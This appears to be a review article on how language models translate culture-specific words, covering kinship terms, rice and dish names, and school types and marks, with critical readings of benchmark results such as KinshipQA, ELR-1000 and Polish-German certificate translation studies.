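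The scoring of the greetings was crude as well. A program searched each reply for an accepted spelling of the expected word. It could miss a regional or inflected form, and it could give credit for a word that appeared only in a note below a greeting to the wrong relative. Of the 1,290 failures, 672 contained another kinship word from the researchers' list, as would be expected if the model had picked the wrong term. Another 351 were in the right script but contained no listed kinship word, so the model may have left the word out or used a valid one missing from the list. Among the 1,020 passes, 312 contained a second kinship word. Nobody has checked a sample by hand to see how often the program was wrong.

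Listing the possible answers in the prompt can help a model a great deal even when it already knows the words. Pashby (2026), in *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap*, gave models English puzzles that stated a few facts about a family and asked how two people were related. The facts used ordinary words in one version and made-up words with definitions in the other, so that *wug* might mean "are siblings". On one set of puzzles with made-up words, Google's Gemma 4 31B got 56.4 percent right when it had to name the relation without a list, and 91.6 percent when the prompt listed the 15 permitted answers, which were ordinary English words such as *aunt*.

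Adding a list raised the score by 35 points without teaching the model any words. Part of the gain may have come from showing the model which labels the marker would accept. This figure can't be subtracted from the gaps in the greetings test, because the tasks and languages differ, but it does make it unsafe to conclude that models know words they fail to use. A better test would ask for the Hindi or Korean word without offering options, and would separately give the model the right word and ask it to write the greeting. Pardasani and Singh propose both for future work.

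### Father's side and mother's side

Some relations in the greetings test come in matching pairs, such as a father's mother and a mother's mother, or a brother's son and a sister's son. The table shows how many percentage points better the five models did, on average, with the relative on the father's or brother's side. A minus sign means they did better with the relative on the mother's or sister's side.

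| Pair | Hindi | Korean | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfathers | +43.3 | +36.7 | +13.3 (same word) |
| Grandmothers | +50.0 | +40.0 | +23.3 (same word) |
| Parents' sisters | +26.7 | −43.3 | +16.7 |
| Siblings' daughters | +46.7 | −13.3 | +3.3 (same word) |
| Siblings' sons | +50.0 | 0.0 | −3.3 (same word) |

Tamil serves as a control because four of its five pairs in the researchers' list use the same word for both relatives. Knowing one side's vocabulary better therefore could not produce a difference in accuracy for those pairs. Accuracy was still 9.2 points higher on the father's or brother's side, averaged over the four pairs, and 23.3 points higher for grandmothers. Differences of that size can evidently arise from chance, prompt wording or scoring.

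The Hindi advantage averages 43.3 points, which is too large to dismiss in this way. It varies widely between models, though, and was 90.0 points for GPT-OSS-120B but 3.3 for GLM-5.1. GPT-OSS-120B used the correct word for a father's mother, *dadiji*, every time, but it also used *dadiji* for a mother's mother.

The Korean average is only 4.0 points because large differences in opposite directions partly cancel out. Part of the result for grandmothers may come from the scoring. The expected word for a mother's mother, *oe-halmeoni*, adds a prefix to *halmeoni*, the expected word for a father's mother, but many Koreans call both women *halmeoni*. A model that always wrote *halmeoni* would score full marks for the father's mother and zero for the mother's mother, even though a Korean family might find nothing wrong with either card. This can't explain why the models did better with the mother's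 side for parents' sisters, since *gomo* (father's sister) and *imo* (mother's sister) are unrelated words.

The Hindi and Korean patterns might arise because models fall back on whichever word is more common in their training text. Pardasani and Singh had no access to that text and make no claim about the cause.

### When a cousin counts as an uncle

*Kinship Data Benchmark for Multi-hop Reasoning* (Sun and Kazakov, 2026) tests whether models can follow the rules by which different societies group their relatives. Its test, KinshipQA, is entirely in English, so a model never has to produce a Tamil or Korean word. Sun and Kazakov generated family trees of 60 to 70 people under the marriage rules of seven kinship systems known from anthropology, turned the facts into simple English sentences, and computed the correct answers from the underlying data. Some of the 3,134 questions ask only about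 relationships by birth, such as who John's father is, while others ask how a particular system classifies someone.

The Hawaiian system has the simplest rule. Every woman of a parent's generation counts as a mother, every man of that generation as a father, and cousins as brothers and sisters. Suppose Keola's mother has a sister, Ana, and his father has a sister, Ruth. One possible question is who Keola's classificatory mothers are, meaning the women who count as his mothers by rule and not by birth. The correct answer is Ana and Ruth, though English speakers would call both women aunts.

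The Omaha system is less intuitive because it moves people between generations. Suppose John's mother has a brother, Tom, who has a son, Ben. What does John call Ben?

1. Tom is John's mother's brother.
2. Ben belongs to the same male line as Tom.
3. The Omaha rule gives the men of that line the same term, whatever their generation.
4. John therefore calls Ben "mother's brother", or roughly "uncle", even if Ben is younger than he is.

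In English, Ben is a cousin. Sun and Kazakov report that a model wrongly answered "cousin" to a question of this kind.

The paper tested six fairly small or mid-priced models: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-32B, Gemma3-27B and DeepSeek-R1-32B. They averaged 94.3 percent correct on questions about the English and Sudanese kinship systems and 81.0 percent on the other five. The "Average" row in the paper's main table gives 96.0 and 81.8 percent, but it covers only the last three models, which are open.

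The next table gives the results by kinship system. The columns for all questions and for cultural questions are averages over the three open models. Anthropologists have traditionally called the English type of system "Eskimo".

| System | Typical rule | All questions | Cultural questions | Rule agrees with birth | Rule overrides birth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English type | parents' siblings are aunts and uncles | 94.3% | 93.8% | – | – |
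| Sudanese | every relation has its own term | 94.2% | 93.8% | – | – |
| Dravidian | father's brother is a father; some cousins are possible spouses | 84.0% | 71.6% | 88.0% | 78.5% |
| Hawaiian | all parents' siblings are mothers and fathers | 82.8% | 63.9% | 90.2% | 72.4% |
| Crow | father's sister's son is a father | 80.6% | 55.2% | 91.4% | 60.9% |
| Iroquois | father's brother is a father, mother's brother is an uncle | 80.2% | 57.6% | 88.7% | 68.5% |
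| Omaha | mother's brother's son is a mother's brother | 77.4% | 44.1% | 91.7% | 51.9% |

Accuracy averaged 90.0 percent when a kinship system's rule agreed with the relation by birth and 66.4 percent when the rule overrode it, a drop of 23.6 points. The drop was largest for Omaha, at 39.8 points, and smallest for Dravidian, at just under 10.

These figures are inconsistent because the score for all cultural questions in a system should lie between the scores for the two kinds of cultural question, but it is lower than both in all five systems. Including the three commercial models would not resolve this, since they did slightly worse on cultural questions than the open ones. The drop appears in every system, so it is probably real, but its exact size is doubtful.

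Longer chains of relatives are not the main explanation. On three-step questions, accuracy was 97.6 percent for the English and Sudanese systems and 68.5 percent for the others. On four-step questions, the two groups were almost level, at 86.7 and 86.1 percent, because most of those questions were only about birth.

Sun and Kazakov argue that models can recite the cultural rules but fail to apply them, and that new model designs may be necessary, but their experiment doesn't establish this. The standard prompt includes facts about the family and the question, but apparently not the rules of the system. A model that answered "cousin" may therefore have failed to recall the Omaha rules rather than failed to apply them. Some questions were also open to interpretation. One model, asked for a woman's classificatory mothers under the Crow system, listed her mother's sister and her mother. The test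 counted this as wrong because the technical term excludes the mother by birth, but the answer is understandable in a system where both women are mothers.

The standard prompt also required an answer without any explanation, which can greatly reduce a model's score. The prompt in Pashby's puzzles did supply the definitions, but Gemma 4 31B still scored 12 points lower with made-up words than with familiar ones when it had to answer immediately. When it could reason first, for up to 512 tokens (short pieces of text), it got more than 99 percent right with both. A later version of *Extracting and Following Paths for Robust Relational Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Alomrani and colleagues, 2024) reports an even larger effect. On a standard set of English family stories, OpenAI's GPT-5 got 28.6 percent right with minimal reasoning and 73.2 percent with a medium amount. The KinshipQA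 scores may therefore be well below what the same models could achieve if they were given the rules and allowed to reason before answering.

### Tests that need both words and rules

The greetings and KinshipQA show that choosing a kinship word and working out a relation can go wrong separately. Models wrote the wrong word in the greetings even though the prompt stated the relation, and they picked the wrong relation in KinshipQA even though every word was English. A complete list of Tamil kinship terms would help with the greetings but not with the Omaha question, and a model that reasoned perfectly about families could still write *chacha* for *tau*. The two studies have no models in common, so they can't show whether the same models tend to have both problems.

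Everyday speech often requires both abilities. The Tamil word *periyappa*, meaning a father's elder brother, combines the words for "big" and "father", so it reflects the Dravidian rule that a father's brother is a kind of father.

Chinese kinship titles are hard to choose because a speaker has to work out the relation, take account of who is older, and find the right title among more than 500, some of which vary by region. Zhang and colleagues had annotators write 73 stories that end in such a problem. With a plain prompt and no answer options, GPT-3.5 gave a correct title for 20.5 percent of the stories, Llama3-70B for 31.5 percent, GPT-4-turbo for 45.2 percent and GPT-4o for 67.1 percent. A method that first extracts the relations from the story and then isolates the chain linking the two people raised GPT-4o's score to 71.2 percent, a gain of only three stories. All of these models date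 from 2024 or earlier, and the later tests with GPT-5 did not include the Chinese stories.

*BanglaSocialBench* (Sijan, Rifat and colleagues, 2026) tested somewhat newer models on 345 family puzzles in Bangla, the main language of Bangladesh. Each puzzle had four options, so guessing would get 25 percent right. Llama 3 8B scored 31.88 percent, Llama-3.3-70B 51.01 percent, Claude Sonnet 4 88.98 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 92.46 percent. The best scores suggest that long chains of relatives were no longer a serious obstacle for good models, at least when given the possible answers.

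However, the answer options sometimes resolved an ambiguity in the puzzle. One puzzle asks how Rashed is related to the daughter of the son of his father's sister's father. That son could be Rashed's father or his father's brother, so the daughter could be Rashed's sister or his cousin. The options include "sister" but not "cousin", so the answer must be "sister".

The right word can also depend on the speaker's community. In Bangladesh, Muslims generally call a mother's sister *khala*, while Hindus call her *mashi*. In a separate part of the test, Sijan and colleagues found that models tended to use Muslim terms for Hindu families more often than Hindu terms for Muslim families. Each model made only 24 to 65 such errors, and at least one sample question is faulty. It asks what a man with a Hindu name calls his mother's mother, but the options leave out *didima*, the usual Hindu word. The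 only option with the right meaning is *nani*, the Muslim word.

### Stories by newer models

None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. The closest is probably *Multilingual in Name Only?*, which collected 93 Urdu stories from GPT-5.1, Qwen-3-Max and DeepSeek-3.1 in November 2025. Native speakers marked the errors by hand, which avoids the weaknesses of an automatic search for words.

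They found 50 places where a story contradicted itself, the facts of the world or ordinary social custom. Eight were in the stories by GPT-5.1, and each of the other two models had 21. Misused kinship terms were the largest group, though the paper doesn't give a separate count. In one DeepSeek story, a wife calls her husband *beta* ("son"). Fifty errors is not many for about 150,000 words, but a model that invents its own story doesn't have to include relatives such as a husband's sister's husband.

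Human annotators can also get these words wrong. The paper criticises a Qwen story in which a man writing to his sister calls her son *bhanja*, and it gives *bhatija* as the correct word. But the paper defines *bhanja* as a sister's son and *bhatija* as a brother's son, so Qwen's word was right unless the paper leaves out a relevant detail of the story.

The researchers also had GPT-5.5 proofread 15 of the stories. It caught a few wrong kinship terms, including *khala* (mother's sister) used in place of *phuphi* (father's sister). The instructions asked it to look for errors of grammar, spelling and sense, but did not mention kinship.

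## Rice and other food words in dictionaries and translation

Some languages use different words for rice at different stages from field to plate. English uses "rice" for both the uncooked grain and the cooked food, but Swahili calls uncooked rice *mchele* and cooked rice *wali*.

| State of the rice | Swahili | Japanese | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| growing, or still in the husk | *mpunga* | *ine* (the plant), *momi* (the grain) | *rice*, *paddy* |
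| husked and raw | *mchele* | *kome* | *rice* |
| husked and raw, with the bran left on | *mchele* plus a description | *genmai* | *brown rice* |
| cooked | *wali* | *gohan* | *rice* |

The Japanese words overlap more than the table suggests. *Gohan* also means a meal, and people use *kome*, or the politer *okome*, for rice as a food in general, so it is normal to praise the *okome* in one's bowl. Other languages also have separate words for raw and cooked rice, such as Indonesian *beras* and *nasi*.

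### Six links, two of them correct

Bella and colleagues show that a popular multilingual database, which they do not name, attaches the Swahili and Japanese words for raw, cooked and brown rice to the single English meaning "rice". Such a database treats any two words attached to the same meaning as translations of each other, so the two Swahili and three Japanese words produce 2 × 3 = 6 links.

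| Swahili | Japanese | Is the link correct? |
|---|---|---|
| *mchele* (raw) | *kome* (raw) | yes |
| *mchele* (raw) | *genmai* (raw, brown) | partly: *genmai* is one kind of *mchele* |
| *mchele* (raw) | *gohan* (cooked) | no |
| *wali* (cooked) | *gohan* (cooked) | yes |
| *wali* (cooked) | *kome* (raw) | no, except where *kome* means rice in general |
| *wali* (cooked) | *genmai* (raw, brown) | no |

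Only two of the six links join words with the same meaning. The link between *mchele* and *genmai* is safe only from *genmai* to *mchele*, because calling brown rice *mchele* is accurate but less specific. Someone who looks up *wali* gets three Japanese words, with nothing to show that only one of them normally means cooked rice.

The problem gets worse as languages have more words for the same English meaning. If one language has m words under that meaning and another has n, the database creates m × n links. Assuming that neither language has synonyms among these words, the number of exact matches can't exceed the smaller of m and n, so the share of exact links can't exceed 1 divided by the larger. For example, if one language has two words and the other has three, at most a third of the links can be exact. Entries therefore tend to be least reliable for the languages with the most precise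 words for a food.

### Tasty raw rice

Machine translation makes the corresponding error when it turns *This rice is tasty* into *Mchele huu ni kitamu*, which Bella and colleagues translate back as "this raw rice is tasty". A diner would say *Wali huu ni mtamu*. *Language Diversity* (Bella, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) cites the same error as an example of correct syntax with an absurd meaning. But the syntax is doubtful too, since *mchele* takes *mtamu* in standard Swahili, not *kitamu*.

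Swahili has no general word for rice, so the system can't avoid choosing between raw and cooked rice, as it could avoid a choice with the general Hungarian word *testvér* ("sibling"). Word frequency may again explain why the system chooses the word for raw rice, since Swahili news about harvests, prices and food aid probably mentions raw rice far more often than cooked rice, though nobody seems to have counted. The same error can occur when a Japanese sentence about *gohan* (cooked rice) is translated into Swahili through English.

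The rice example is weaker than the one about the younger brother. An elder brother can't be three years younger than the speaker, but a shopkeeper pointing at a sack could reasonably call the raw rice in it tasty, meaning that it will taste good when cooked. The translation is therefore wrong at a meal but may be right at a market. Bella and colleagues call errors of this kind systematic, and they support this with a 50-sentence test for kinship but only one sentence for rice.

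### Why compilers started from WordNet

WordNet groups English words that share a meaning into sets, such as one for *car* and *automobile*. Each set has a definition, an identification number and a place in a hierarchy of broader and narrower meanings. Compilers add Swahili by attaching its words to the matching sets. A program can then find the Japanese equivalent of a Swahili word by looking for a Japanese word with the same number.

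WordNet offered about 100,000 meanings, by far the widest coverage of any similar resource, according to Bella and colleagues. Compilers had to match a new language to WordNet only once to connect it to every other language in the database. They could also reuse WordNet's hierarchy of meanings, so a program could work out that a Swahili word named a kind of food without anyone having entered that fact in Swahili.

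The drawback is that a meaning without an English word has no number. A compiler can either leave out *wali*, an everyday word, or attach it to "rice", which creates false links.

WordNet includes familiar expressions as well as single words, and it has an entry for *brown rice*. A careful compiler could have attached *genmai* there, which would have left four links under "rice", two of them correct. The false links between raw and cooked rice come from the database's design, but the ones involving *genmai* look like ordinary mistakes that somebody could fix without changing that design.

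Hindi has *bhāt* for cooked rice, so a database built on Hindi could connect *wali* to *gohan* correctly. Some newer databases, including BabelNet and the second version of the Open Multilingual Wordnet, do not tie their meanings to any one language, and they score as less biased on Bella and colleagues' measure. But even the UKC, which has a separate concept for uncooked rice, took its original concepts from WordNet, an English database. In January 2022 the UKC had about 106,000 concepts, and *Language Diversity* reports only 400 additions to the original set.

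### Unfamiliar dishes and places

People in Tanzania, Japan and England all know what cooked rice is, even though their words for rice make different distinctions. Other words are hard to translate because the thing itself is unfamiliar. In the Italian Alps, a *malga* is a summer pasture together with the buildings where herders stay and make cheese. Many *malghe* also serve meals to walkers, so "mountain restaurant" is a fair translation in a story about a hike but would mislead readers of a report on cattle. German speakers in the Alps use *Alm* for much the same thing, and Scots has *shieling* for a hut on summer grazing land, but most English speakers have no everyday word with a similar meaning.

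These two problems need different solutions. To translate *rice* into Swahili, a system needs context showing whether the rice is cooked, and the reader needs no explanation once the right word is chosen. English has no everyday word for *malga*, so more context won't help the system find one. The translation can borrow the word, as English did with *pizza*, but may need to explain what the place is. Borrowing the English word *rice* wouldn't help Swahili readers, because Swahili already has separate words for cooked and uncooked rice.

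In a database, a new entry for "cooked rice" would immediately connect words in Swahili, Japanese, Indonesian and Hindi, while a new entry for a local dish might have only one word attached to it for years. This may be why the UKC keeps some Kannada words for rice dishes in its Kannada word list and has not yet added their meanings to the concepts shared by all languages.

### Four ways to translate *misto quente*

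A Brazilian *misto quente* is a hot ham-and-cheese sandwich. *Multilingual Reasoning Cascades Need More Context* (2026) illustrates a type of translation error with a Portuguese sentence meaning "a *misto quente* is a sandwich made with bread", which becomes *A hot mix is a sandwich made with bread*. Each word is plausibly translated, but "hot mix" is not the name of a food, and a translator has at least four better options.

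| Option | English version | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Borrow | *misto quente* | the meaning, for readers who don't know the dish |
| Describe | *toasted ham and cheese sandwich* | the name and the connection with Brazil |
| Substitute | *croque-monsieur* | accuracy: this is a French sandwich, often with a white sauce |
| Generalise | *toasted sandwich* | the filling, including the ham |

The best choice depends on the text. A description suits a menu, but in the sentence above it would produce "a toasted ham and cheese sandwich is a sandwich made with bread", which is true but uninformative, so borrowing works better there. A writer with enough space can combine the two, as in *misto quente (toasted ham and cheese sandwich)*, and lose almost nothing. This fits Bremerman and colleagues' finding that readers generally liked translations with an added explanation.

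Using a more general word is riskier for food than it was for brothers. *Toasted sandwich* is accurate, but a customer who doesn't eat pork could order one without knowing it contains ham. A general word may omit the only detail that matters to someone who avoids an ingredient because of an allergy or their religion.

Losing a dish's name is also a problem, because people use it to order the dish or look it up. Language models seem to rely on names too. In *CulturalMenuBench*, Zeng, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked models which regional Chinese cuisine a dish came from. The models were 7 to 18 percentage points more accurate when given only the dish's name than when given a picture of it.

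A user can tell a language model whether to favor fidelity or naturalness. Yuan and colleagues compared ordinary translations with translations from two prompts, one telling the model to preserve the meaning closely and avoid unstated information, the other telling it to write naturally for readers in the target culture. Without instructions, most models produced translations closer to those from the first prompt. The second prompt raised GPT-4o's naturalness score from 4.61 to 4.94 out of 7 and lowered its fidelity score from 5.10 to 4.94. That looks like a reasonable trade, but DeepSeek-V3.2 got worse on all five measures, including naturalness. The sentences came from novels, so the effect on menus could be different.

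### Tests with recipes and dish names

The most revealing food test so far comes from *ELR-1000* (Joshi, Gogoi and colleagues, 2025), which collected 1,060 recipes in ten languages, including Bodo, Khasi and Santhali, from rural cooks in eastern India, most of them women. The test used only three recipes from each language, which native speakers translated into English. Six language models translated the same recipes, once with no help and once with background on the language and its speakers, sample translations, and instructions to preserve cultural terms and the structure of the recipe.

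One recipe shows the kind of thing that went wrong.

| Translation | Dish | Equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Human | star fruit and fish curry | wok, lid, ladle, mortar and pestle, bowl, knife, vegetable basket |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no help | bamboo shoot and fish | pan, knife, cutting board, spatula, bowl, ladle, gas stove |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with help | star fruit with fish | mortar and pestle, chopping board, knife, stirring spoon, large cooking pot, cleaver, bowl |

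Without the extra information, Gemini changed the main ingredient, dropped the mortar and pestle and added a gas stove. With it, Gemini restored the star fruit and the mortar but kept the chopping board, which Joshi and colleagues say cooks in these communities almost never use. The human version isn't perfectly literal either, since its *wok* probably replaces the name of an Indian pan.

Other models made equally serious mistakes. They translated silkworms in Bodo recipes as mushrooms or ordinary meat, and repeatedly translated *jhingi* as prawns. *Jhingi* is ridge gourd, a vegetable, and the models probably confused it with the Hindi word *jhinga*, which means prawn. English has names for star fruit, silkworms and ridge gourds, so lexical gaps don't explain these errors. The models misinterpreted the source and filled in something plausible. These errors are dangerous because the translations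 read smoothly, so an English reader has no reason to suspect that the prawns in a recipe should be a vegetable.

All six models did better with the extra information. Mistral Small 3.1 rose from 1, the lowest score on a five-point scale, to 4 or more in some cases. Joshi and colleagues added all the help at once, so the experiment can't show whether the background, the examples or the instructions made the difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, but one of the two AI judges was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from the same family. People checked only a sample of the scores, and with three recipes per language the ranking could easily change, so the examples of ingredients are better evidence than the scores.

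Work by Zeng and colleagues suggests that dish names are the hardest part of a recipe to translate. To build a test that is mainly about understanding pictures, they took recipes from a Chinese website, restored the original names of foreign dishes and translated the instructions into the languages of the dishes' home countries. Three language models then voted on the translations for 412 dishes, approving about 90 percent of the dish names and more than 98 percent of the ingredient lists and cooking instructions. Native speakers who checked the Hindi, British English and Vietnamese items found that some names had become too generic.

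That pattern makes sense, since cooking instructions mostly use ordinary words while dish names often have no equivalent. But the 90 percent figure doesn't mean that systems translate dish names that accurately in general. AI judges may approve a generic name that a local cook would reject, and translating an Italian dish's Chinese name back into Italian is a different task from explaining the dish to a Chinese reader.

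Yuan and colleagues list a 2023 test called CulturalRecipes, which concerns adapting recipes to another culture rather than translating them. Replacing an ingredient that readers can't buy may be a good adaptation, but it is an error in translation, so scores from the two kinds of test are not comparable.

None of these studies reports how often a system confuses raw and cooked rice. The Indian recipes could not have revealed the Swahili error, because a model translating them into English can write *rice* for both.

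### Tests of cultural terms in general

*On the Systematic Challenges of Culturally Loaded Machine Translation* (2026) criticises earlier tests for covering only particular subjects, such as food. The broader tests published in 2026 include food alongside names, customs and figures of speech, but don't score it separately.

The closest work is CanMT, a test based on novels. Yuan and colleagues used it to score translations of different types of culture-specific terms for accuracy in context and suitability for readers in the target culture.

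| Type of term | Accuracy in context (out of 7) | Suitability for readers (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Geography and nature | 5.03 | 5.30 |
| Organisations and institutions | 4.88 | 5.05 |
| Material culture | 4.64 | 4.85 |
| Social customs | 4.58 | 4.83 |
| Abstract or figurative expressions | 4.39 | 4.73 |

The scheme, adapted from one by the translation scholar Peter Newmark, groups food with clothes, houses and transport under material culture. The table therefore suggests only that food terms are probably harder than place names and easier than figures of speech. GPT-5-nano gave the scores. It agreed with the two human raters about as well as they agreed with each other, though the comparison left out items on which the humans differed by more than two points.

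Yuan and colleagues also checked whether models could pick the right translation of a term from a list. Models translated sentences better when they had recognised the terms in them. Qwen2.5-72B averaged 5.11 for accuracy on those sentences and 4.52 on the others. But models still translated some recognised terms badly, much as models in the Hindi and Korean greetings test failed to write kinship words they had chosen correctly.

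In *Be My Cheese?* (Van Doren, Ford and colleagues, 2026), seven models translated five English marketing emails into 15 languages, and five native speakers of each language rated the results from 0 to 3. References to holidays averaged 2.20 and cultural concepts 2.19, compared with 1.65 for idioms and 1.45 for puns. The title comes from *will you brie mine?*, which several translations turned into "be my cheese", keeping the food but losing the pun. The test included only 13 cultural concepts, among them *koozies* (insulating sleeves for drinks) and *sweetheart*, so it doesn't show how well models translate dish names.

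The test in *Cultivar*, by Chen, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), mostly covers names of people and places. They took 200 sentences from FLORES, a widely used translation test with content from English sources, and adapted them to 27 combinations of language and place. GPT-5.5 replaced the names and other local details, and people who had lived in each place corrected the results. A Chinese sentence could then be about China, Singapore, Britain or the United States with much the same structure. Thirty-two open-weight models translated the original and adapted sentences into English.

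The main measure was BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a reference translation. Adapting the sentences lowered BLEU by only 0.49 points on average, but the effect varied by place. A Chinese speaker also counted the errors ten models made on three of the Chinese versions, and the last column is calculated from those counts.

| Chinese sentences about | Change in BLEU | Errors | Errors, not counting the spelling of Chinese names |
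|---|---|---|---|
| United States | +0.92 | 199 | 199 |
| Britain | −1.03 | 279 | 279 |
| China | −1.51 | 277 | 223 |
| Singapore | −4.29 | not counted | – |

Chen and colleagues conclude that training data favours American content. The comparison with Britain supports this, since both sets of sentences are about English-speaking countries. The comparison with China is less clear, because 54 of the 78 extra errors in the Chinese content involved spelling Chinese names in the Latin alphabet, a task that the American sentences don't require. Only 12 of the 755 errors in all three versions concerned idioms or culturally specific expressions, so *Cultivar* provides hardly any evidence about food.

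BLEU is a poor way to check translations of such expressions. In *From Words to Worlds*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) compared automatic scores with human judgements of whether Chinese cultural terms had been translated correctly into English. The correlation, where 1 would be perfect agreement, was 0.30 for BLEU and 0.45 for COMET, a newer measure that uses a trained model. Turning cooked rice into raw rice, or a gourd into prawns, may change only one word relative to the reference and so lower the BLEU score very little.

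## School systems and qualifications

Bella and colleagues mention school systems as a problem area but don't test any school words. The most direct test is Pietrzak's *Człowiek versus maszyna* ("Human versus machine", 2025), which compares German translations of Polish school certificates by DeepL, Google Translate and ChatGPT. An older study covers Italian university course descriptions. Nobody seems to have measured how often translation systems get school types, year numbers and marks wrong across a range of languages.

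### Words that depend on a school law

A *Gymnasium* in the German sense is a type of school that exists under German law, so England has none. A translator into English therefore has to choose between a somewhat similar English institution and an explanation. By contrast, English has no single word for a father's elder brother, but English families do include such relatives.

The words that look most alike are often the worst choices.

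| Word | What it usually means | Usual ages | Tempting translation | What that would mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German *Gymnasium* | academic secondary school leading to the *Abitur*, which gives access to university | 10 to 18 or 19 | English *gymnasium* | a sports hall |
| French *lycée* | upper secondary school | 15 to 18 | German *Lyzeum* | historically, a girls' school |
| English *public school* | old, fee-charging private school | 13 to 18 | French *école publique* | a state school |
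| American *high school* | secondary school, usually open to everyone in the area | 14 to 18 | German *Hochschule* | a university or similar institution |

*College* is harder still because its meaning varies within English. Americans use it for undergraduate study. In England, a sixth-form college teaches pupils aged 16 to 18, Eton College is a secondary school and Balliol College is part of Oxford University. A French *collège* takes children from about 11 to 15, so translating it as *college* makes an ordinary twelve-year-old sound unusually advanced.

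In *Begriffe des Bildungswesens und ihre Deutsch ↔ Spanisch*, Gruhn (2022) sorts German and Spanish school terms by whether they have a full equivalent in the other language, a partial one or none. Gruhn identifies false friends as the most frequent source of errors in translating certificates. For example, a German *Bachelor* is a university degree, but the Spanish *bachillerato* is the last two years of school.

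Countries that share a language can also use the same school vocabulary differently. A 5 in mathematics is a fail in Germany and Austria but a good mark in Switzerland, where 6 is the best. A system translating a school report from German can't explain the 5 correctly without information about which country the report came from.

Reforms cause similar problems over time. Poland introduced a three-year lower secondary school called the *gimnazjum* in 1999 and had closed the last ones by 2019. Its pupils were about 13 to 16, so *Gymnasium* would be a bad German translation. In the same period, the *liceum*, the Polish school that prepares pupils for university, went from four years to three and back to four. The words on a certificate can therefore mean different things depending on its date.

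### Three translations of one school record

A German school record might contain the sentence *Jonas besucht die 10. Klasse eines Gymnasiums und hat in Mathematik eine 2.* The school type, year number and mark each cause a different problem for a reader in England.

| Method | English version | What the reader might wrongly infer |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | *Jonas attends the 10th class of a gymnasium and has a 2 in mathematics.* | Jonas goes to a sports hall, is 14 or 15, and is doing badly in mathematics |
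| Nearest equivalent | *Jonas is in Year 11 at a grammar school and has a 7 in mathematics.* | Jonas passed an entrance test at about 11 and got the 7 in a national examination |
| Description | *Jonas is in the tenth year of school at a Gymnasium (an academic secondary school) and has a 2 in mathematics, which means "good" on a scale from 1 (best) to 6.* | the 2 may be an examination result |

The literal version is the worst. German pupils in the tenth class are usually 15 or 16, the age of English pupils in Year 11. The mark is even more misleading, because the national examinations English pupils take at 16 are graded from 9 down to 1, and a 2 is well below the standard pass of 4.

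The version with the nearest equivalents reads best, but several of its details are false. Admission to a *Gymnasium* usually depends on a primary school's recommendation or the parents' choice, whereas English grammar schools select pupils by a test. The 7 is a guess, and another translator might reasonably write 6. For an American reader, *tenth grade* would be right and *high school* would sound natural, but the reader would probably not realise the school is academically selective.

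The description is clumsy but accurate, and it seems the best choice for an admissions office. A novelist could write *grammar school* instead, because no admissions decision depends on it. A broader term such as *secondary school* is also accurate, but it leaves out that this type of school leads to university, which may be what the reader most needs to know.

Matching school years by number does not always match pupils' ages. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), which tests what models know about the foundations of early reading, matches Kenya's Grade 1 with England's Year 1, and Kenyan pre-primary classes with the English Reception year. Kenyan children normally start Grade 1 at six, while English children start Year 1 at five. The match may be sensible for a reading test, where the amount of teaching matters, but a translator who used it on an enrolment form could put a child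 in the wrong class.

Polish and German schools both mark from 1 to 6, but 6 is the best mark in Poland and the worst in Germany. If a system copies a Polish 5 ("very good") unchanged into a German translation, it reads as a German 5 ("poor"), and a very good pupil appears to be failing. Polish certificates avoid this by writing the marks out in words, but an informal list of marks or an email from a parent may give only the numbers.

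German universities often convert foreign marks with a rule called the modified Bavarian formula:

x = 1 + 3 × (Nmax − N) / (Nmax − Nmin)

Here N is the foreign mark, Nmax is the best possible mark and Nmin is the lowest pass. In Polish schools the best mark is 6 and the lowest pass is 2, so a 5 becomes 1 + 3 × (6 − 5) / (6 − 2) = 1.75, between "very good" and "good" in Germany. The formula treats the steps between marks as equal and ignores how many pupils get each mark, so 1.75 is an administrative convention. A translator who wrote 1.75 on the certificate would be replacing the mark the school awarded with a calculated one.

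Pietrzak points out that translators have no authority to decide whether a Polish degree is equal to a German one. In Poland, that job belongs to a recognition office within the National Agency for Academic Exchange. The usual advice is to leave degree titles in the original and, if necessary, explain them in a footnote. DeepL and Google Translate turned a teacher's Polish title *mgr* into *M.A.*, which is a reasonable guess at its meaning but implies an equivalence that a translator isn't supposed to certify.

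### Polish certificates in German

Pietrzak took 14 words and phrases from three Polish certificates and translated them with the free versions of the three systems. He asked ChatGPT only to translate the text into German, without saying who would read it. The table shows some of the results.

| Polish phrase | DeepL | Google Translate | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| *liceum ogólnokształcące* (general upper secondary school) | *Gymnasium* | *Gymnasium* | *Allgemeinbildendes Lyzeum* |
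| school-leaving certificate of a *liceum* for adults | *Abitur* certificate for adults | school-leaving certificate for adults | school-leaving certificate of an evening *Gymnasium* |
| State Examination Commission | correct | State Examinations Office | correct |
| *przysposobienie obronne* (civil defence as a school subject) | "defence training" | "defensive training" | *Wehrkunde* |

*Gymnasium* is a partial match for *liceum*. Both schools end with an examination that gives access to university, but Pietrzak notes that a *liceum* lasts four years and a *Gymnasium* six to nine. This translation would probably not mislead a university deciding whether a pupil may apply, but someone reading a CV might wrongly conclude that the pupil had been at an academic school since the age of ten.

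Pietrzak prefers *allgemeinbildende Oberschule*, roughly "general upper school", as a description that doesn't suggest any particular type of German school. But Saxony and Brandenburg, the two German states with the longest borders with Poland, have schools called *Oberschulen*, which normally finish after the tenth year without the *Abitur*. A reader in Dresden could therefore conclude that the pupil was not qualified for university, which would be a worse mistake than getting the length of the course wrong.

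For the adult certificate, DeepL and Google Translate left out the type of school. Pietrzak warns that a reader might assume the certificate came from a *technikum*, a technical school whose pupils can take the same examination. ChatGPT kept the school type but added that it was an evening school, which is not in the Polish. Leaving out the detail again seems safer than adding a false one, as with the choice between a vague word for a sibling and a false one for an elder brother.

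Google Translate's "examinations office" is a clearer error, because in Germany a *Prüfungsamt* organises university examinations. ChatGPT's *Wehrkunde* is a good functional match, but Pietrzak associates it with the former East German school system, so it might suit an old certificate but would look odd on a recent one.

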